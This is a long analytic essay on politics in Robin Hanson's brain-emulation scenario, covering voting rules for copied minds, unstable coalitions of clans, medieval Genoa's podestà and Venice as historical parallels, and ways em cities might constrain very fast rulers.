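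A city that kept this rule would have to restrict copying. In the 2013 LessWrong discussion *Ideas wanted*, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked how democracy could survive among ems. One reply predicted that such a city would end up with either a huge majority of copies who can't vote or an underworld of illegal copies. The government would repress the illegal copies brutally, because it would owe full rights to any copy that existed.

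Hanson thinks votes weighted by speed are more feasible. If clan i runs copies at speeds sᵢ₁, sᵢ₂ and so on, measured in multiples of human speed, its votes are:

votes of clan i = sᵢ₁ + sᵢ₂ + … ≈ hardware spending of clan i / cost of one em at human speed

X then has 1,000 × 1 votes and Y has 1 × 1,000, so their totals are equal. The rule is also arguably fair. As one commenter on LessWrong noted, a four-year term lasts forty subjective years for an em who runs at ten times human speed, so that em has more at stake in the election.

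The drawback is that a clan can buy votes by buying speed. Another commenter replied that there are probably cheaper ways to turn money into influence, but that depends on what the vote decides. To go from 10 to 20 per cent of the votes, a clan has to run extra ems on hardware equal to 12.5 per cent of what the city's ems already use, because 22.5 is 20 per cent of 112.5. If those ems do no useful work, this is a very expensive way to influence one month's budget, though it might be a bargain if the vote would change the constitution permanently.

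If the city measured speeds only on polling day, a clan could gain votes more cheaply by renting hardware for that day. To prevent this, the city would have to average speeds over a longer period, and so keep records of how fast every em ran, when, and for which clan. It would also have to check that a computer was running an em and not just repeating a useless calculation. Hanson accepts that the monitoring would be intrusive. Sealed meters could protect privacy by releasing only each clan's total, but a coalition that controlled the meters could still give itself extra votes.

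The 2013 discussion produced several other ways to count copies:

| Rule | Votes of X and Y | What the city must check |
|---|---|---|
| One em, one vote | 1,000 to 1 | How many ems exist |
| Votes only after a delay | 1,000 to 1 once the delay is over | When each copy began |
| One original vote, split among copies | 1 to 1 | Who copied whom |
| A representative built from pooled memories | About 1 to 1 | Which memories are duplicates |
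| Votes weighted by speed | 1,000 to 1,000 | How fast every em runs |

The argument for a voting delay is that copies should vote only after they have become different people, much as children wait 18 years. A delay would stop a clan from multiplying just before an election and merging again afterwards. But a kilo-em experiences 18 years in less than a week, so a clan could start copying a week early. Eighteen calendar years would be longer than the em era, which Hanson expects to last only a year or two. Even a one-month delay would leave about half of all ems without a vote if the population doubled every month.

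Copies may also fail to diverge. A commenter argued that competition favours families of copies who vote together. A government could hardly fix this by deciding how copies must differ, the commenter added, because if it chose differences to make copies vote differently, it might as well choose the policies itself.

Splitting the vote avoids these problems. When an em makes a copy, the two share its voting power, so the balance of votes changes only when somebody changes their mind. Merkle's rule for new members, which halves the weight of whoever adopts them, works in much the same way. A clan therefore keeps its founder's single vote forever, however large it grows. If 10,000 people were scanned and 1,000 of them founded clans that did nearly all the work, the other 9,000 clans would hold 90 per cent of the votes but little of the money.

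Clans would probably trade votes, but *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* explains that the usual kind of market equilibrium typically doesn't exist for them. In its example with three voters, Maud and Mary prefer one option and Eve prefers the other, so Eve needs to buy only one vote. If the price is high enough for Maud to sell, Mary may want to sell too. Eve won't pay for both, so one vote is left unsold and the price falls. But if votes are nearly free, Maud and Mary would rather buy than let Eve win. Because a vote is valuable only when it decides the result, buyers have a reason to negotiate for a whole majority at once, which is much the same as forming a coalition.

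Under one proposal, each em would contribute some of its memories, such as losing a child or living in poverty, to a composite mind that then governs. Copies would have few distinct memories to add, so copying would bring little extra influence. This wouldn't be possible in Hanson's scenario, though, because engineers there don't understand brains well enough to assemble one from parts.

One commenter thought copying posed no special problem for democracy. On this view, an election is a peaceful way to find out which side would win a civil war, so it doesn't matter how a party got its supporters. The losers accept the result because they would probably lose the war too. This is a better argument for Hanson's rule than for one vote per em, since a billion ems who can barely move would be useless in a fight. A clan's hardware is a better guide to its strength than its number of copies, and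 a clan whose votes roughly match its strength has less to gain from ignoring an election.

### Why no majority is safe

Even if every clan has the right number of votes, a majority can still use them to take from everyone else. Suppose three clans, A, B and C, have equal votes and must divide 300 units of city revenue by majority. They start with an equal division:

1. A and B replace (100, 100, 100) with (150, 150, 0). Each gains 50.
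2. C now has nothing, so it can afford to make B a generous offer. B and C vote for (0, 170, 130).
3. A makes C an offer in turn, and they vote for (140, 0, 160).
4. A and B can then return to (150, 150, 0), which gives A another 10 and B another 150.

No division of the 300 units would end this. A division (a, b, c) is safe only if every pair of clans already has all 300 units between them, because otherwise that pair could vote to take the rest. So a + b, a + c and b + c must each be at least 300. Adding these gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 900, but the clans have only 300 units to divide, so 2(a + b + c) is 600. The same problem arises for human political parties, and the LessWrong post *Split a dollar game* came out of research on how Switzerland distributes government seats.

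The clans gain very little from these changes. Over the four divisions, A and C receive an average of 97.5 units each and B receives 105, all close to the 100 they started with. If lobbying and moving hardware use up 10 units per change, the city has lost 30 units over the three changes. This is a simple version of the waste that Hanson expects. No clan can avoid it by staying out of politics, because the others would then divide its share.

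A coalition of clans also couldn't easily claim that it was helping the poor. Hanson thinks ems would have little of the inequality between families that has motivated most redistribution in history. Taking from one clan to help another would tend to move money from poor individuals to rich ones, because a giant clan is rich mainly from having many members, most of whom earn barely enough to keep running.

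Firms have some protection against coalitions that fill the management with their friends. Such a coalition will usually reduce profits, and Hanson expects hostile takeovers to have more support in the em economy than they do now, so an outside buyer could remove it. Cities have less of this protection because they are harder to buy.

Real majorities are often much more stable than the one in this example. The political scientist Grofman and Scott Feld examined voters' preferences among presidential candidates in 1980. They found every possible order of preference among individual voters, but the electorate's collective ranking still made sense on a left-right scale. Grofman expects most majority decisions to be fairly central and stable when voters choose a position along two or three dimensions, even though cycles are possible in theory.

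If clans in an em city disagree about how much cooling to build, those that want a moderate amount can usually defeat either extreme. But three clans dividing the 300 units have no moderate position to settle on, since any two can gain by leaving out the third. Coalitions will therefore cause more trouble when the city divides money or space than when it sets a common standard.

Hanson's reading of human history also casts some doubt on his forecast. In *Friends, Factions, and Status*, an essay on Overcoming Bias, he writes that most ancient societies had a single dominant coalition, and that most democratic cities still do. Larger democracies have often settled into two factions of about equal strength, whose members change only in rare realignments. If em cities behaved like human ones, the usual danger might be that one coalition always wins.

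### What can stop the cycle?

The simplest way to stop coalitions from repeatedly replacing one another is to give one clan a veto. Suppose no division among clans A, B and C can pass without A. A and B move from (100, 100, 100) to (150, 150, 0), then A offers C a deal at (225, 0, 75), then A offers B one at (270, 30, 0). A gains each time, while B and C take turns accepting smaller shares. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) gives the general reason. If a player without a veto has any share, a winning coalition can take that share and divide it. The city would be stable, but A would end up with nearly everything.

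The same paper shows that clans can do better if they expect to divide the revenue again and again. Suppose they agree to keep the equal division, and also agree that if A ever joins B in taking C's share, B and C will divide the revenue without A from then on. If a unit in the next period is worth δ units now, A compares:

keeping the agreement: 100 + 100δ + 100δ² + … = 100/(1 − δ)

breaking it: 150 now, then nothing

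Clan A keeps the agreement if its discount factor δ is above one third. Ems should easily meet this condition. If the city divides its revenue daily and capital doubles every month, a unit of revenue tomorrow is worth about 0.98 units today, so δ is about 0.98. If every other pair of clans faces similar threats, no clan can find a coalition partner.

These threats work by turning the partners against each other, so they fail if the partners can pay each other in secret. B would still do well after the agreement broke down, and could compensate A. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* considers allies who can make such payments, and ems would be good at arranging them. The two clans could send spurs into a safe to negotiate, and only the agreed price would need to leave it.

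Clans could also fix in advance how any coalition must share its gains. Suppose the city requires winners to divide everything equally. A and B again vote for (150, 150, 0), but now C can offer B only 150 instead of 170, so B has no reason to leave. *Solidarity to achieve stability* (2023) proves more generally that some coalition structure is always stable if the sharing rule satisfies solidarity, which roughly means that when circumstances change, the members who remain in a coalition all gain or all lose together.

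Equal division passes this test, and so does the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the members' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each member the same fraction of its largest possible gain, fails it and can leave every coalition unstable. But a fixed rule only protects the winners from each other, and C still gets nothing. The city would also have to stop C from offering B a secret bonus.

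A coalition may also hold together because each member fears being expelled next. *Political Economy Lectures 4 and 5* (Acemoglu, 2026) sets out a model where a coalition can expel some of its members if the rest hold more than a fraction α of its power. Members prefer smaller coalitions because each then has a larger share of the power. Suppose three clans have powers of 3, 4 and 5, and a simple majority of power is enough to expel a member. Any two clans could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then hold more than half of the remaining power and could expel its partner. The weaker clan foresees this and refuses, so all three stay.

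A stricter voting rule can make a small clan less safe. If expulsion requires more than two thirds of the power, the clans with 4 and 5 can still expel the clan with 3, since they have 9 of the 12. Afterwards, neither can expel the other, because that would take more than 6 of the remaining 9. The rule thus removes the small clan's only protection, which was the risk that one of the larger clans would later expel the other, so they go ahead.

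Speed-weighted votes also let a clan that takes its rivals' wealth buy more votes. *Majority rule with dollar voting* (Jordan 2001) studies the extreme case where voting strength equals wealth and any coalition with more than half the wealth can take everything. If clans A, B and C have 100 units each, A and B can still take C's wealth and move to (150, 150, 0). This time C can't break them up by joining with either of them, because the new pair would have exactly half the wealth and would need more than half.

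With four clans of 75 units each, no clans join to expel another. Three of them could take everything and have 100 each, but then two of those three could expel the third. Jordan shows that the balanced outcomes are those where one player has exactly half the wealth, or where a power-of-two number of players, such as 4 or 512, divide the wealth equally.

A thousand equal clans would not be balanced. A group of 512 could take everything from the other 488 and then hold together. A bare majority of 501 could give each member a larger share, but 256 of them would then form a majority and could expel the other 245. A real city is unlikely to settle on exactly 512 clans, but equality among many clans is no protection if a majority can take everything, and a clan that grows from half the wealth to slightly more than half no longer needs allies.

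### Limiting what a coalition can win

Hanson expects ems to try many policies to limit coalitions. The most useful would reduce what a majority can take, because every cycle in the last two sections began with a majority that could redivide whatever it liked.

#### Rules against clan nepotism

Hanson expects favouritism within clans to be a worse problem than family favouritism is for humans, and thinks ems would need strong policies to suppress it. An em official may have a hundred million clan-mates, all qualified for the same work, compared with the few cousins a human official might find jobs for. Hanson thinks nepotism could also make professional experts less reliable, so ems would depend on them less. For example, a certificate that a cooling pipe is safe would be weak evidence if the inspector and the designer belonged to the same clan.

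Human organisations already have rules against favouritism. *Friends, Factions, and Status* mentions firms that limit nepotism, judges who step aside when they know a party, and teachers who may not grade their relatives. Ems could also run tests that humans can't. In his chapter on law, *Rules*, Hanson suggests using split tests on spurs to detect unconscious bias. An employer could show 100 spurs of one manager the same job application, naming the manager's own clan for 50 of them and another clan for the other 50. If 40 of the first group recommended hiring and only 25 of the second did, the clan name would almost certainly be the reason.

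These rules make an office less valuable to the clan that holds it, but they do little to stop clans from trading favors. A John can hire Marys while a Mary elsewhere hires Johns, and each manager would pass the test for bias toward his or her own clan. The city could also test for bias toward allies if it knew who they were. When one clan supplies most of the experts in a field, strict rules would leave few qualified people to judge their work, and clans would fight over which exceptions to allow.

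#### Keeping politics out of the courts

Hanson interprets several legal rules as attempts to protect courts from coalitions. For example, the ban on hearsay (a witness repeating what somebody else said) discourages members of a faction from lying for one another. His other examples include limits on statistical evidence about groups and the erasing of juvenile records. In *Rules* he argues that clans may be better than human families at forming coalitions, so em law may need stronger protections against them.

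Em courts would find it difficult to decide whether to allow evidence about groups. A person's ethnicity or religion is very weak evidence of whether he committed a particular theft. But if 30 out of 100 copies of an em stole when they had the same opportunity, that is quite informative about the next copy. Banning such evidence would reduce an em court's accuracy more than a similar ban reduces a human court's, but allowing it would let a hostile coalition convict a clan's members for what their copies did. Ems have a better substitute for hearsay, since a court may be able to question an archived copy from just before the event.

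Independent courts reduce what a majority can take from clan C, because the majority can't use a false accusation to seize C's hardware, but they don't prevent it from passing a tax that falls only on C. A constitution could ban taxes that single out one clan, but a tax on "cooling engineers" might still do so if most cooling engineers were copies of one woman. Clans would then fight over who appoints the judges who interpret the ban.

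#### Random juries

Hanson includes random juries in his list of new institutions, but other writers make the detailed arguments for them. *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy* (2025) proposes that elected legislators put forward options and large random juries choose between them. Politicians would keep their expertise and partisanship but no longer make the final decision. Jurors would serve short terms because citizens who serve for longer could become as polarised and corrupt as elected legislatures.

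Abramson, in the *William & Mary Law Review*, discusses a different benefit, which the legal scholar Heather Gerken calls second-order diversity. Juries differ from case to case, so each group is in charge some of the time, and no single jury has to look like the population.

The size of the jury determines which of these benefits the city gets. Suppose a coalition has 55 per cent of the speed-weighted population, and every juror votes with their side. In an ordinary election the coalition always wins. With random juries of 11, it wins about 63 per cent of cases, and with juries of 1,001, about 99.9 per cent. A large jury represents the city more accurately, but it gives a disciplined majority nearly everything. To share power among clans, the city would need small juries and would have to accept some odd decisions.

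Small juries would also make lobbying less rewarding, since nobody knows in advance which clans will be drawn. The city could draw 11 ems by lot, put a spur of each into a safe, release only a one-bit verdict and then end the spurs. A briber could never see how any juror voted, but he could ask another copy of that juror the same question and get a good idea of the answer, which human bribers can't do.

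Juries make the prize harder to win reliably but don't make it smaller, so a coalition would try to influence which options juries see. If every proposal takes something from clan C, C will lose whichever one the jury prefers.

#### Auctions and decision markets

Hanson's proposed combinatorial auctions would leave coalitions less to win through politics. He argues that they avoid the lobbying that afflicts centralised organisations. Officials would not decide who gets the city centre, so they could not sell that decision, and a coalition that wanted another clan's blocks would have to pay for them. Clans could still cheat by bidding under false names, and they would still argue over the size of lots and the limits on what each clan may win.

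The clans would also argue over the auction revenue. If the auction raises 300 units and a majority may spend them as it likes, the three clans would again compete to form that majority. Hanson's plan to spend the revenue on utilities and investors helps because it leaves less to divide. Returning any surplus to bidders in fixed proportions would leave even less, although the clans would have to agree on the proportions once.

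Decision markets, which Hanson also proposed, are less suitable for dividing the 300 units. Every division in the example has the same total, so their prices would be equal. But if each change reduces the city's value by 10 units, traders will price every change below the existing division, and none will be adopted. This would end the cycle but make the existing division permanent, so clans would have a strong reason to fight for the best position before the markets opened. A coalition could also get a transfer approved by attaching it to something useful. If a cooling main adds 20 units to the city's value, a bill that builds it and moves 50 units from C to A still raises the total by 10 after the loss from the change.

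In *Questions about Futarchy*, Gelman (2005) suggests that formal decision rules suit organisations that agree on their goals and need to justify their decisions carefully, whereas futarchy would apply them to choices that people now settle by bargaining, persuasion and manoeuvre. He also asks what happens when the markets approve two conflicting proposals, or when there are thousands to compare. Somebody would have to narrow them down, perhaps by a kind of primary election. A coalition that can't influence the prices could still decide which proposals reach the markets.

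The clans may agree well enough on the goal of a cooling main for a market to work, at least if no clan is rich and determined enough to manipulate it. They don't agree at all on how to divide the revenue, so a fixed rule or a small jury seems better for that decision.

A majority could also ignore the market. *The real reason futarchists are doomed*, an essay on LessWrong, raises the concern that nobody inside a futarchy would have a motive to oppose a majority coalition that acted against the forecasts. A commenter replied that factions might respect a market as American factions respect the Supreme Court, because each expects to need its protection one day. The same calculation kept clan A loyal to the equal division. It works best when coalitions change often, because a coalition that expects to stay in power has little need of protection.

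The city could appoint someone to enforce its rules against a coalition of a majority of clans. But an enforcer strong enough to defeat that coalition might also be strong enough to take over the city, a danger that the clans of medieval Genoa also faced.

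## Balance between clans in medieval Genoa

Genoa dealt with that danger for more than a century by hiring an outsider with a small force of his own. *Building a State*, a chapter of the economist Avner Greif's 2006 book on institutions, explains how. A Genoese clan was a group of noble families with common ancestors, not a set of copies, but it posed a similar problem because it outlived its members, acted as a unit in politics, and had enough soldiers to try to take over the city.

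### Why rival clans kept the peace

Genoa had no effective ruler when its residents formed a commune, a sworn association under elected consuls, shortly after 1096. Greif focuses on two clans, the Manecianos and the Carmadinos, both descended from a tenth-century viscount. Together they could raid foreign ships and ports, or use their fleet to win from foreign rulers trading privileges such as lower customs duties or their own quarter in a port. Rulers granted privileges partly to stop the raids, so each new privilege left less to gain from piracy.

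In Greif's model, the clans share the income from both sources each year, spend some of it on soldiers, and then decide whether to attack each other. The winner of a war keeps all later income from privileges but loses its partner in piracy. In slightly simplified form, a clan keeps the peace if:

λ(I + R) − m ≥ sV − k

Here λ is the clan's share of the city's income, I and R are the yearly incomes from privileges and piracy, and m is what the clan spends on soldiers. The clan's chance of winning a war is s, its yearly income from ruling alone is V, and the cost of the war, spread over later years, is k.

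Suppose the clans share everything equally, k is 10, and the city earns 40 from privileges and 60 from piracy. Each clan gets 50. Even a certain victory would bring only 40 − 10 = 30, so neither needs soldiers to deter the other.

Suppose the clans could win more privileges, which would raise that income to 100 and cut income from piracy to 20. Each clan's share would rise from 50 to 60, but ruling alone would now be worth 100. If each had to spend 15 on soldiers to deter the other, it would keep only 45. Both clans would therefore refuse the new privileges, even though they would raise the city's income from 100 to 120. Greif proves more generally that if the number of privileges that maximises total income would require the clans to arm against each other, each clan prefers to stop at a smaller number.

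### From consuls to civil war

The consuls kept the peace from 1099 to 1154, but by 1143 the clans were spending heavily on walls and towers to protect themselves from each other. Genoa also won few trading privileges, while Pisa, with at most 60 per cent of Genoa's population, had them from Spain to Byzantium. One clan, the Visconti, held 65 per cent of Pisa's known leadership posts until 1153, so it could expand trade without worrying that a rival would use the proceeds to overthrow it.

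The two Genoese clans served together as consuls between 1102 and 1105, around the time Genoa gained privileges through the First Crusade. The Manecianos then governed the city's ports and quarters in the East, gradually came to treat them as their own, and refused to pay the annual lease. They had little to gain from new privileges they would have to share, and after 1122 they practically abandoned the consulate. The Carmadinos took the lead and looked for privileges in Spain instead, with little success.

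In 1154 Emperor Frederick Barbarossa crossed the Alps to regain control of northern Italy. An outside enemy makes ruling alone less attractive, because the winner of a civil war has to face that enemy without its old partner. If the threat cuts V from 100 to 50 in the example, attacking the other clan brings at most 40, and each clan can safely keep its full 60. The clans shared the consulate again that year, for the first time in 49 years. By 1162 Genoa had privileges in all the main trading centres of the Mediterranean, and within nine years its long-distance trade had grown to as much as fourteen times the 1155 level.

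The threat receded in 1164, when civil war in Germany kept the emperor away. The clans couldn't return to their old arrangement, since the city was now a much richer prize and piracy mattered less. When piracy brings in almost nothing and the cost of war is small compared with the prize, Greif's condition implies that peace fails if a clan's chance of winning, even against a rival that spends everything on defence, is greater than its share of the income. The rival can't easily buy such a clan off with a larger share, because the clan can spend the extra money on soldiers. The clans fought mainly in 1164–69 and 1189–94, and the Manecianos controlled the consulate from 1171 to 1189.

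### The podestà's contract

In 1194 Emperor Henry VI, Barbarossa's son, demanded Genoese ships for his conquest of Sicily. The Carmadinos refused to take part and threatened to set up a rival commune. The emperor's agent then proposed that a podestà, an outsider appointed by the emperor, govern the city, and both clans joined the campaign. When this podestà died in Sicily, the Genoese chose a successor without asking Henry, ignored his threats, and kept the office.

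Greif describes these terms:

- The podestà served as judge, administrator and military commander, usually for one year. He and his soldiers then had to leave and stay away for several years.
- The city paid him generously. He brought his own judges and soldiers, enough to help one clan against another but too few to hold the city.
- A council with members from each part of the city chose him, under the supervision of the outgoing podestà, so that no clan could control the choice.
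- Neither he nor his close relatives could socialise with the Genoese, marry them, buy property in the city or do business there. He moved from quarter to quarter until the city built him a residence.
- After his term he had to stay for fifteen days while auditors examined his conduct, and he paid fines for any breach of the rules.

The podestà's force was too small to stop a clan by itself. In Greif's model, it still deterred attacks because the podestà would fight beside a clan that resisted but would not defend one that gave in.

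Suppose that control of Genoa is worth 300 to a clan and 200 to the podestà, that fighting costs each of them 10, and that the podestà's salary is 40. A clan that attacks may promise to reward the podestà for his help, but once it has won, it has no reason to pay him more than he could expect to gain by fighting it for control of the city. If he has a 5 per cent chance of beating the clan, he expects to gain 0.05 × 200 − 10 = 0, so he can't believe any promise of a reward.

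If he joins the defending clan instead, and this gives them a 75 per cent chance of winning, he expects 0.75 × 40 − 10 = 20. The defender also has a good reason to fight, because he will help only if it fights. The attacker already has half of the city's income, worth 150, and would be risking that for a one-in-four chance of 300.

A stronger podestà would have been less reliable. If he had a 40 per cent chance of beating the clan, he could expect 70 from fighting it. The clan could then credibly promise him 70, which is more than his salary.

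The podestà's reputation probably helped too, since many Italian cities hired podestàs and a good record could win him another post. No podestà ever tried to take over Genoa. Trade grew by at least 6 per cent a year between 1191 and 1214, compared with 3 per cent over the previous three decades, and the population more than tripled between 1200 and 1300.

### Why it failed

Greif dates the end of the system to 1339, after about 145 years. It depended on the clans being roughly equal in strength. In the example, an attack becomes worthwhile once the podestà and the defender together have less than about a 50% chance of winning. Each clan could therefore gain from a rival's temporary weakness, and they all kept building fortifications, recruiting clients and teaching their members to take revenge. The podestà had good reason to keep the clans in balance during his year in office, but no reason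 to weaken their hold on their members.

Prosperity further weakened the balance between the clans by raising the value of seizing the city, while the punishment for a failed attempt stayed limited. It also enriched families outside the old clans, who formed their own armed factions. The clans responded by forming alberghi, alliances of families that adopted a common surname by contract. By the fifteenth century about thirty alberghi dominated the city.

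In 1311 Genoa submitted to Henry VII, king of Germany. According to Petti Balbi's *Uno dei fallimenti di Enrico VII*, he was the first foreign lord the city turned to for internal peace, and his brief rule set a precedent for others. Greif cites a count of 39 revolts and civil wars in the two centuries after 1339. Daily government seems to have held up fairly well despite these conflicts. Shaw (2018) finds in *Principles and Practice in the Civic Government of Fifteenth-Century Genoa* that it generally worked by consensus between 1435 and 1464, even while rivals competed to become doge, the head of state.

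### How Venice differed

Venice also had powerful clans and a formal government much like Genoa's, but Venice stayed peaceful. In *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, Greif and Laitin (2004) explain the difference by what each clan expected the others to do. A Genoese clan expected its rival to seize power whenever it could, while a Venetian clan expected the others to defend the system by force against anyone who tried.

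Venice also divided the gains from trade evenly among its clans. As trade grew, every clan had more to lose if the system collapsed, and years of peace led people to think of themselves as Venetians first. *Constraining Elites* (Smith and Al-Bawwab 2016) emphasises Venice's complicated elections, term limits and oaths of office, which members of the elite had an incentive to enforce against one another.

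Greif and Laitin think Venice's clans were probably more equal in wealth and military strength at the start than Genoa's. If so, an em city that wanted Venice's kind of order would need to establish it early, before a few clans pulled ahead. Venice was stable, but after about 1300 a shrinking circle of rich families controlled its government.

### How good is the evidence?

Genoa had far more than two political families. Filangieri (2023), in *Il Comune*, counts about fifty in the governing group in the 1130s and 1140s, and nearly ninety between 1160 and 1190. Greif says that other clans allied themselves with the main two, and he leaves them out for simplicity. His own figures suggest that this omits a lot, since the Manecianos held only 18 per cent of consular posts while they led the consulate, and the Carmadinos held 13 per cent while they led it. Filangieri also connects the hiring of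 a podestà with a partial closing of the governing group, which had admitted many new families for decades.

The dates are uncertain too. Filangieri's earlier thesis, *Famiglie e gruppi dirigenti a Genova (secoli XII-metà XIII)* (2010), dates the start of the new regime to 1190–91 and describes consuls and podestàs alternating up to 1216. By that account, the clans kept fighting for several years after the first podestà arrived, and in some later years Genoa governed itself without one.

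Other critics object to the method, which combines historical narrative with game theory. Hedoin (2017) summarises complaints that such studies depend too much on rational choice, rely on unobservable factors, and produce no testable results. Pollock's *Is Game Theory of Any Value for the Historical Analysis of Institutions?* quotes a reviewer of Greif's book who raises a related difficulty, that the same visible arrangements can lead to radically different results if hidden beliefs decide what happens.

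Pisa had a podestà from 1190, but by 1199 the Visconti had regained power, and they then controlled the office. Greif can explain this by saying that Pisa's podestà served a different purpose from Genoa's. But his theory is hard to test if we can tell which kind of podestà a city had only by seeing who ended up in charge.

The contract is the most convincing part of Greif's account, because its rules are on record and closely fit their supposed purpose. His claim that fear between clans held back trade is weaker, since much of its support comes from a single comparison with Pisa.

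### A price has no soldiers

Greif does not discuss emulations; this reference makes the comparison between the podestà and Hanson's institutions. Auctions and decision markets are meant to be neutral between clans, as the podestà was. They also avoid the risk that a podestà would marry into a clan or make himself ruler. But the podestà had soldiers, while auctions and markets need someone else to enforce their results. If a clan loses the auction for the block it occupies and refuses to leave, someone still has to cut off its electricity, even though the bids show that another clan values the block more.

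Better forecasts alone wouldn't have kept the peace in Genoa either. The clans in Greif's model know each other's strength exactly, but they still fight when no division of the income is both acceptable to each of them beforehand and safe from attack afterwards.

A decision market could help the clans avoid an arms race if it used the right outcome measure. In the first example, new privileges raise the city's income from 100 to 120, so the city would accept them if it followed a market that forecast income. If the market forecast income after military spending, the city would reject them, because the clans would have only 90 left. The second measure leads to a better decision, but the city stays at 100. With someone to keep the peace, the clans could have taken the privileges and kept most of the 120.

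An em city could hire a podestà from a clan with no other members there. That clan would have a reputation to protect in every city where its copies worked. Terms could be short in clock time, since a kilo-em lives through a year in less than nine hours and a fifteen-day audit would take about 22 minutes. But if one clan had more guards and hardware than all the others together, a small outside force could not give the others the advantage, and a large one might be worth bribing or might seize the city.

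The city could instead follow Venice and rely on the other clans to punish any clan that defied an auction or a market. Publishing the results would help, because everyone would know at once when a clan had defied them. Each clan would still need to believe that the others would join in the punishment, which is harder to believe when they depend on the offender for electricity.

Genoa eventually had a financial institution that its warring factions respected. After Venice defeated the city in 1381, Genoa could not repay its debts and gave its creditors control of various taxes. The creditors organised themselves as the Bank of San Giorgio, which came to administer most of the towns under Genoese rule. Machiavelli observed that anyone who took power in Genoa had to respect the bank's rights, because it had money, weapons and influence.

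## City rulers and competition between cities

Genoa deliberately kept its podestà too weak to hold the city alone. It would be much harder to limit an em ruler in this way. Hanson thinks strong central rulers are more feasible among ems than among humans because a leader can run faster than everyone else, put spurs in the most trusted posts, and use safes to reassure wary citizens.

### Ruling at high speed

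A ruler with 1,000 senior officials can spend 36 seconds of a ten-hour day on each of them. If the officials are kilo-ems and the ruler runs at a million times human speed, he has ten subjective hours for each official's report. He uses as much hardware as 1,000 kilo-ems, a very small share of the total in a city of billions.

His speed also protects him from plots. While kilo-em conspirators hold a one-hour meeting, he has about six weeks to find out and respond. Killing him would achieve little because he could be restored from an archive copy, which Hanson thinks ems can afford to save every five subjective minutes. Farnam Street (2017), summarising *The Dictator's Handbook*, describes a leader's rule as unstable at its start and during a terminal illness. An em who hands power to a younger copy of himself might avoid both periods.

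He couldn't run at top speed all the time, though. If an official spoke for one minute, the speech would last almost 17 subjective hours for the ruler. Hanson also expects ems to grow inflexible and uncompetitive within a few subjective centuries, and at top speed the ruler would live through three centuries in less than three hours. He would probably run at the speed of his officials most of the time and speed up for hard decisions and emergencies.

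Citizens can rent fast hardware too, so an auditor could run as fast as the ruler. But if the ruler controls the hardware and can refuse the auditor power and cooling, speed mainly helps the ruler.

### Spurs in trusted posts

Human rulers rely on people who could betray them. According to Farnam Street, a leader usually survives as long as his essential supporters expect more from him than from a rival. Every Soviet leader from 1917 until the 1980s ruled until he died, except Khrushchev, who had broken promises to his cronies.

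Suppose a ruler collects 1,000 credits a month and needs 100 commanders and tax collectors, each of whom could earn 6 credits a month from a rival. He has to pay more than 600 a month to keep them. If his own spurs fill 90 of the posts, he needs only a little over 60 for the other 10 people, plus the cost of hardware for the spurs. He also loses 90 employees who might have refused to carry out an illegal order.

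*Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (2024) argues that a state needs agents loyal to its central leaders, but that investors need protection from those same agents. Spurs give the ruler loyal agents but make investors harder to protect. Relying on spurs would also conflict with the strong rules against clan nepotism that Hanson forecasts ems will need. Staffing the treasury with copies of the ruler is an extreme form of nepotism, so a city that enforced such rules would have to forbid one of its ruler's main sources of strength.

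Simulations offer another way to control officials. Hanson expects ems to agree to spend some time in simulations that they can't distinguish from reality, so an official who is offered a bribe may suspect a test and refuse it. In principle, citizens could also test the ruler by simulating a day on which a decision market recommends his dismissal. But a convincing change of government would need many active, intelligent background characters, which Hanson thinks are usually too expensive for virtual worlds. Faking a bribe is much cheaper, so simulations would probably work better for controlling officials than for controlling the ruler.

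### What a safe can prove about a ruler

In *Bits Of Secrets* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that a politician could prove his good intentions to a jury of voters by letting copies of the jurors watch everything he has done for the last few months. The copies would watch inside a safe, so his secrets would stay there.

A fast ruler would make the test almost useless. Suppose he spends ten subjective hours in one calendar day planning to seize power, and the jurors inspect 1,000 subjective hours of that day at random. If he is a kilo-em, running at a thousand times human speed, they have about a 34 per cent chance of seeing some of the planning. If he runs at a million times human speed, the chance is about 0.04 per cent. A city that relied on safes would need to limit how fast its ruler could run or how much time he could spend unobserved.

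Hanson also worries that somebody inside the safe might threaten to hurt the other person's original. He proposes an independent judge who is hard to hurt and can void the result. A strong ruler can hurt almost anyone in the city, so the judge would have to come from outside, as the podestà did. To save money, Hanson suggests letting people bet on what each safe would report and running only a small percentage of the safes.

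The right to open a safe matters as much as its design. If only the ruler can call for an inspection, he can prove the claims that favour him and decline to discuss the rest. Citizens would learn much more if they could demand an inspection on any day, because a refusal would count against him.

### Keeping a promise to obey the markets

Hanson expects some competitive cities to commit themselves to decision markets. In an Overcoming Bias post about the governance of organisations, he argues that the people in charge block changes only if those changes would hold them accountable. A city ruler who behaved this way would welcome decision markets as a source of advice but resist being bound by them.

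Investors who own the city would have a financial reason to care how it is run. In *Why Not For-Profit Government?* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposes letting investors choose a government's managers and share its profits, as they do in the firms that employ about three quarters of American workers. An Econlib post on a similar proposal objects that competition, more than the corporate form, makes firms tolerably efficient. A government with a monopoly wouldn't face competition.

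Owners also need a way to dismiss a ruler who commands the guards. In *Three homeworks for Professor Hanson* (Unqualified Reservations, 2010), the blogger Curtis Yarvin relies on a cryptographic chain of command. In one version, weapons would work only for someone with valid keys from the board the shareholders chose. Yarvin concedes that nobody has really tested such locks. *Checked Power* (Anomaly UK, 2016) says that shareholders of a sovereign company could not enforce their votes without them.

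In an em city, the locks could also control the computers that the guards run on. But if the economy doubles every month, at least half of all hardware is less than a month old, and whoever runs the factories could build new computers without the locks. Locks also wouldn't stop a ruler from hiding money in the accounts.

A ruler may still behave well because he needs new investment. PanAm Post's *Why I Would Like to Live in a Privately Run City* (2014) argues that a private city that robbed its investors would attract few new ones. Whether this is enough depends on how long the ruler expects to stay. Suppose he earns 1 credit this month and his pay doubles every month with the city. Capital doubles every month too, so each later payment is also worth 1 credit today:

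value of keeping the job for T months = 1 + 2/2 + 4/4 + … = T

A ruler who could seize 10 credits today but would lose his job for it will keep his promise only if he expects to rule for more than ten months. A kilo-em would experience those ten months as over 800 years, far longer than Hanson expects an em to remain competitive. The ruler's clan might last that long, so the owners would do better to contract with the clan and hold it liable for his actions.

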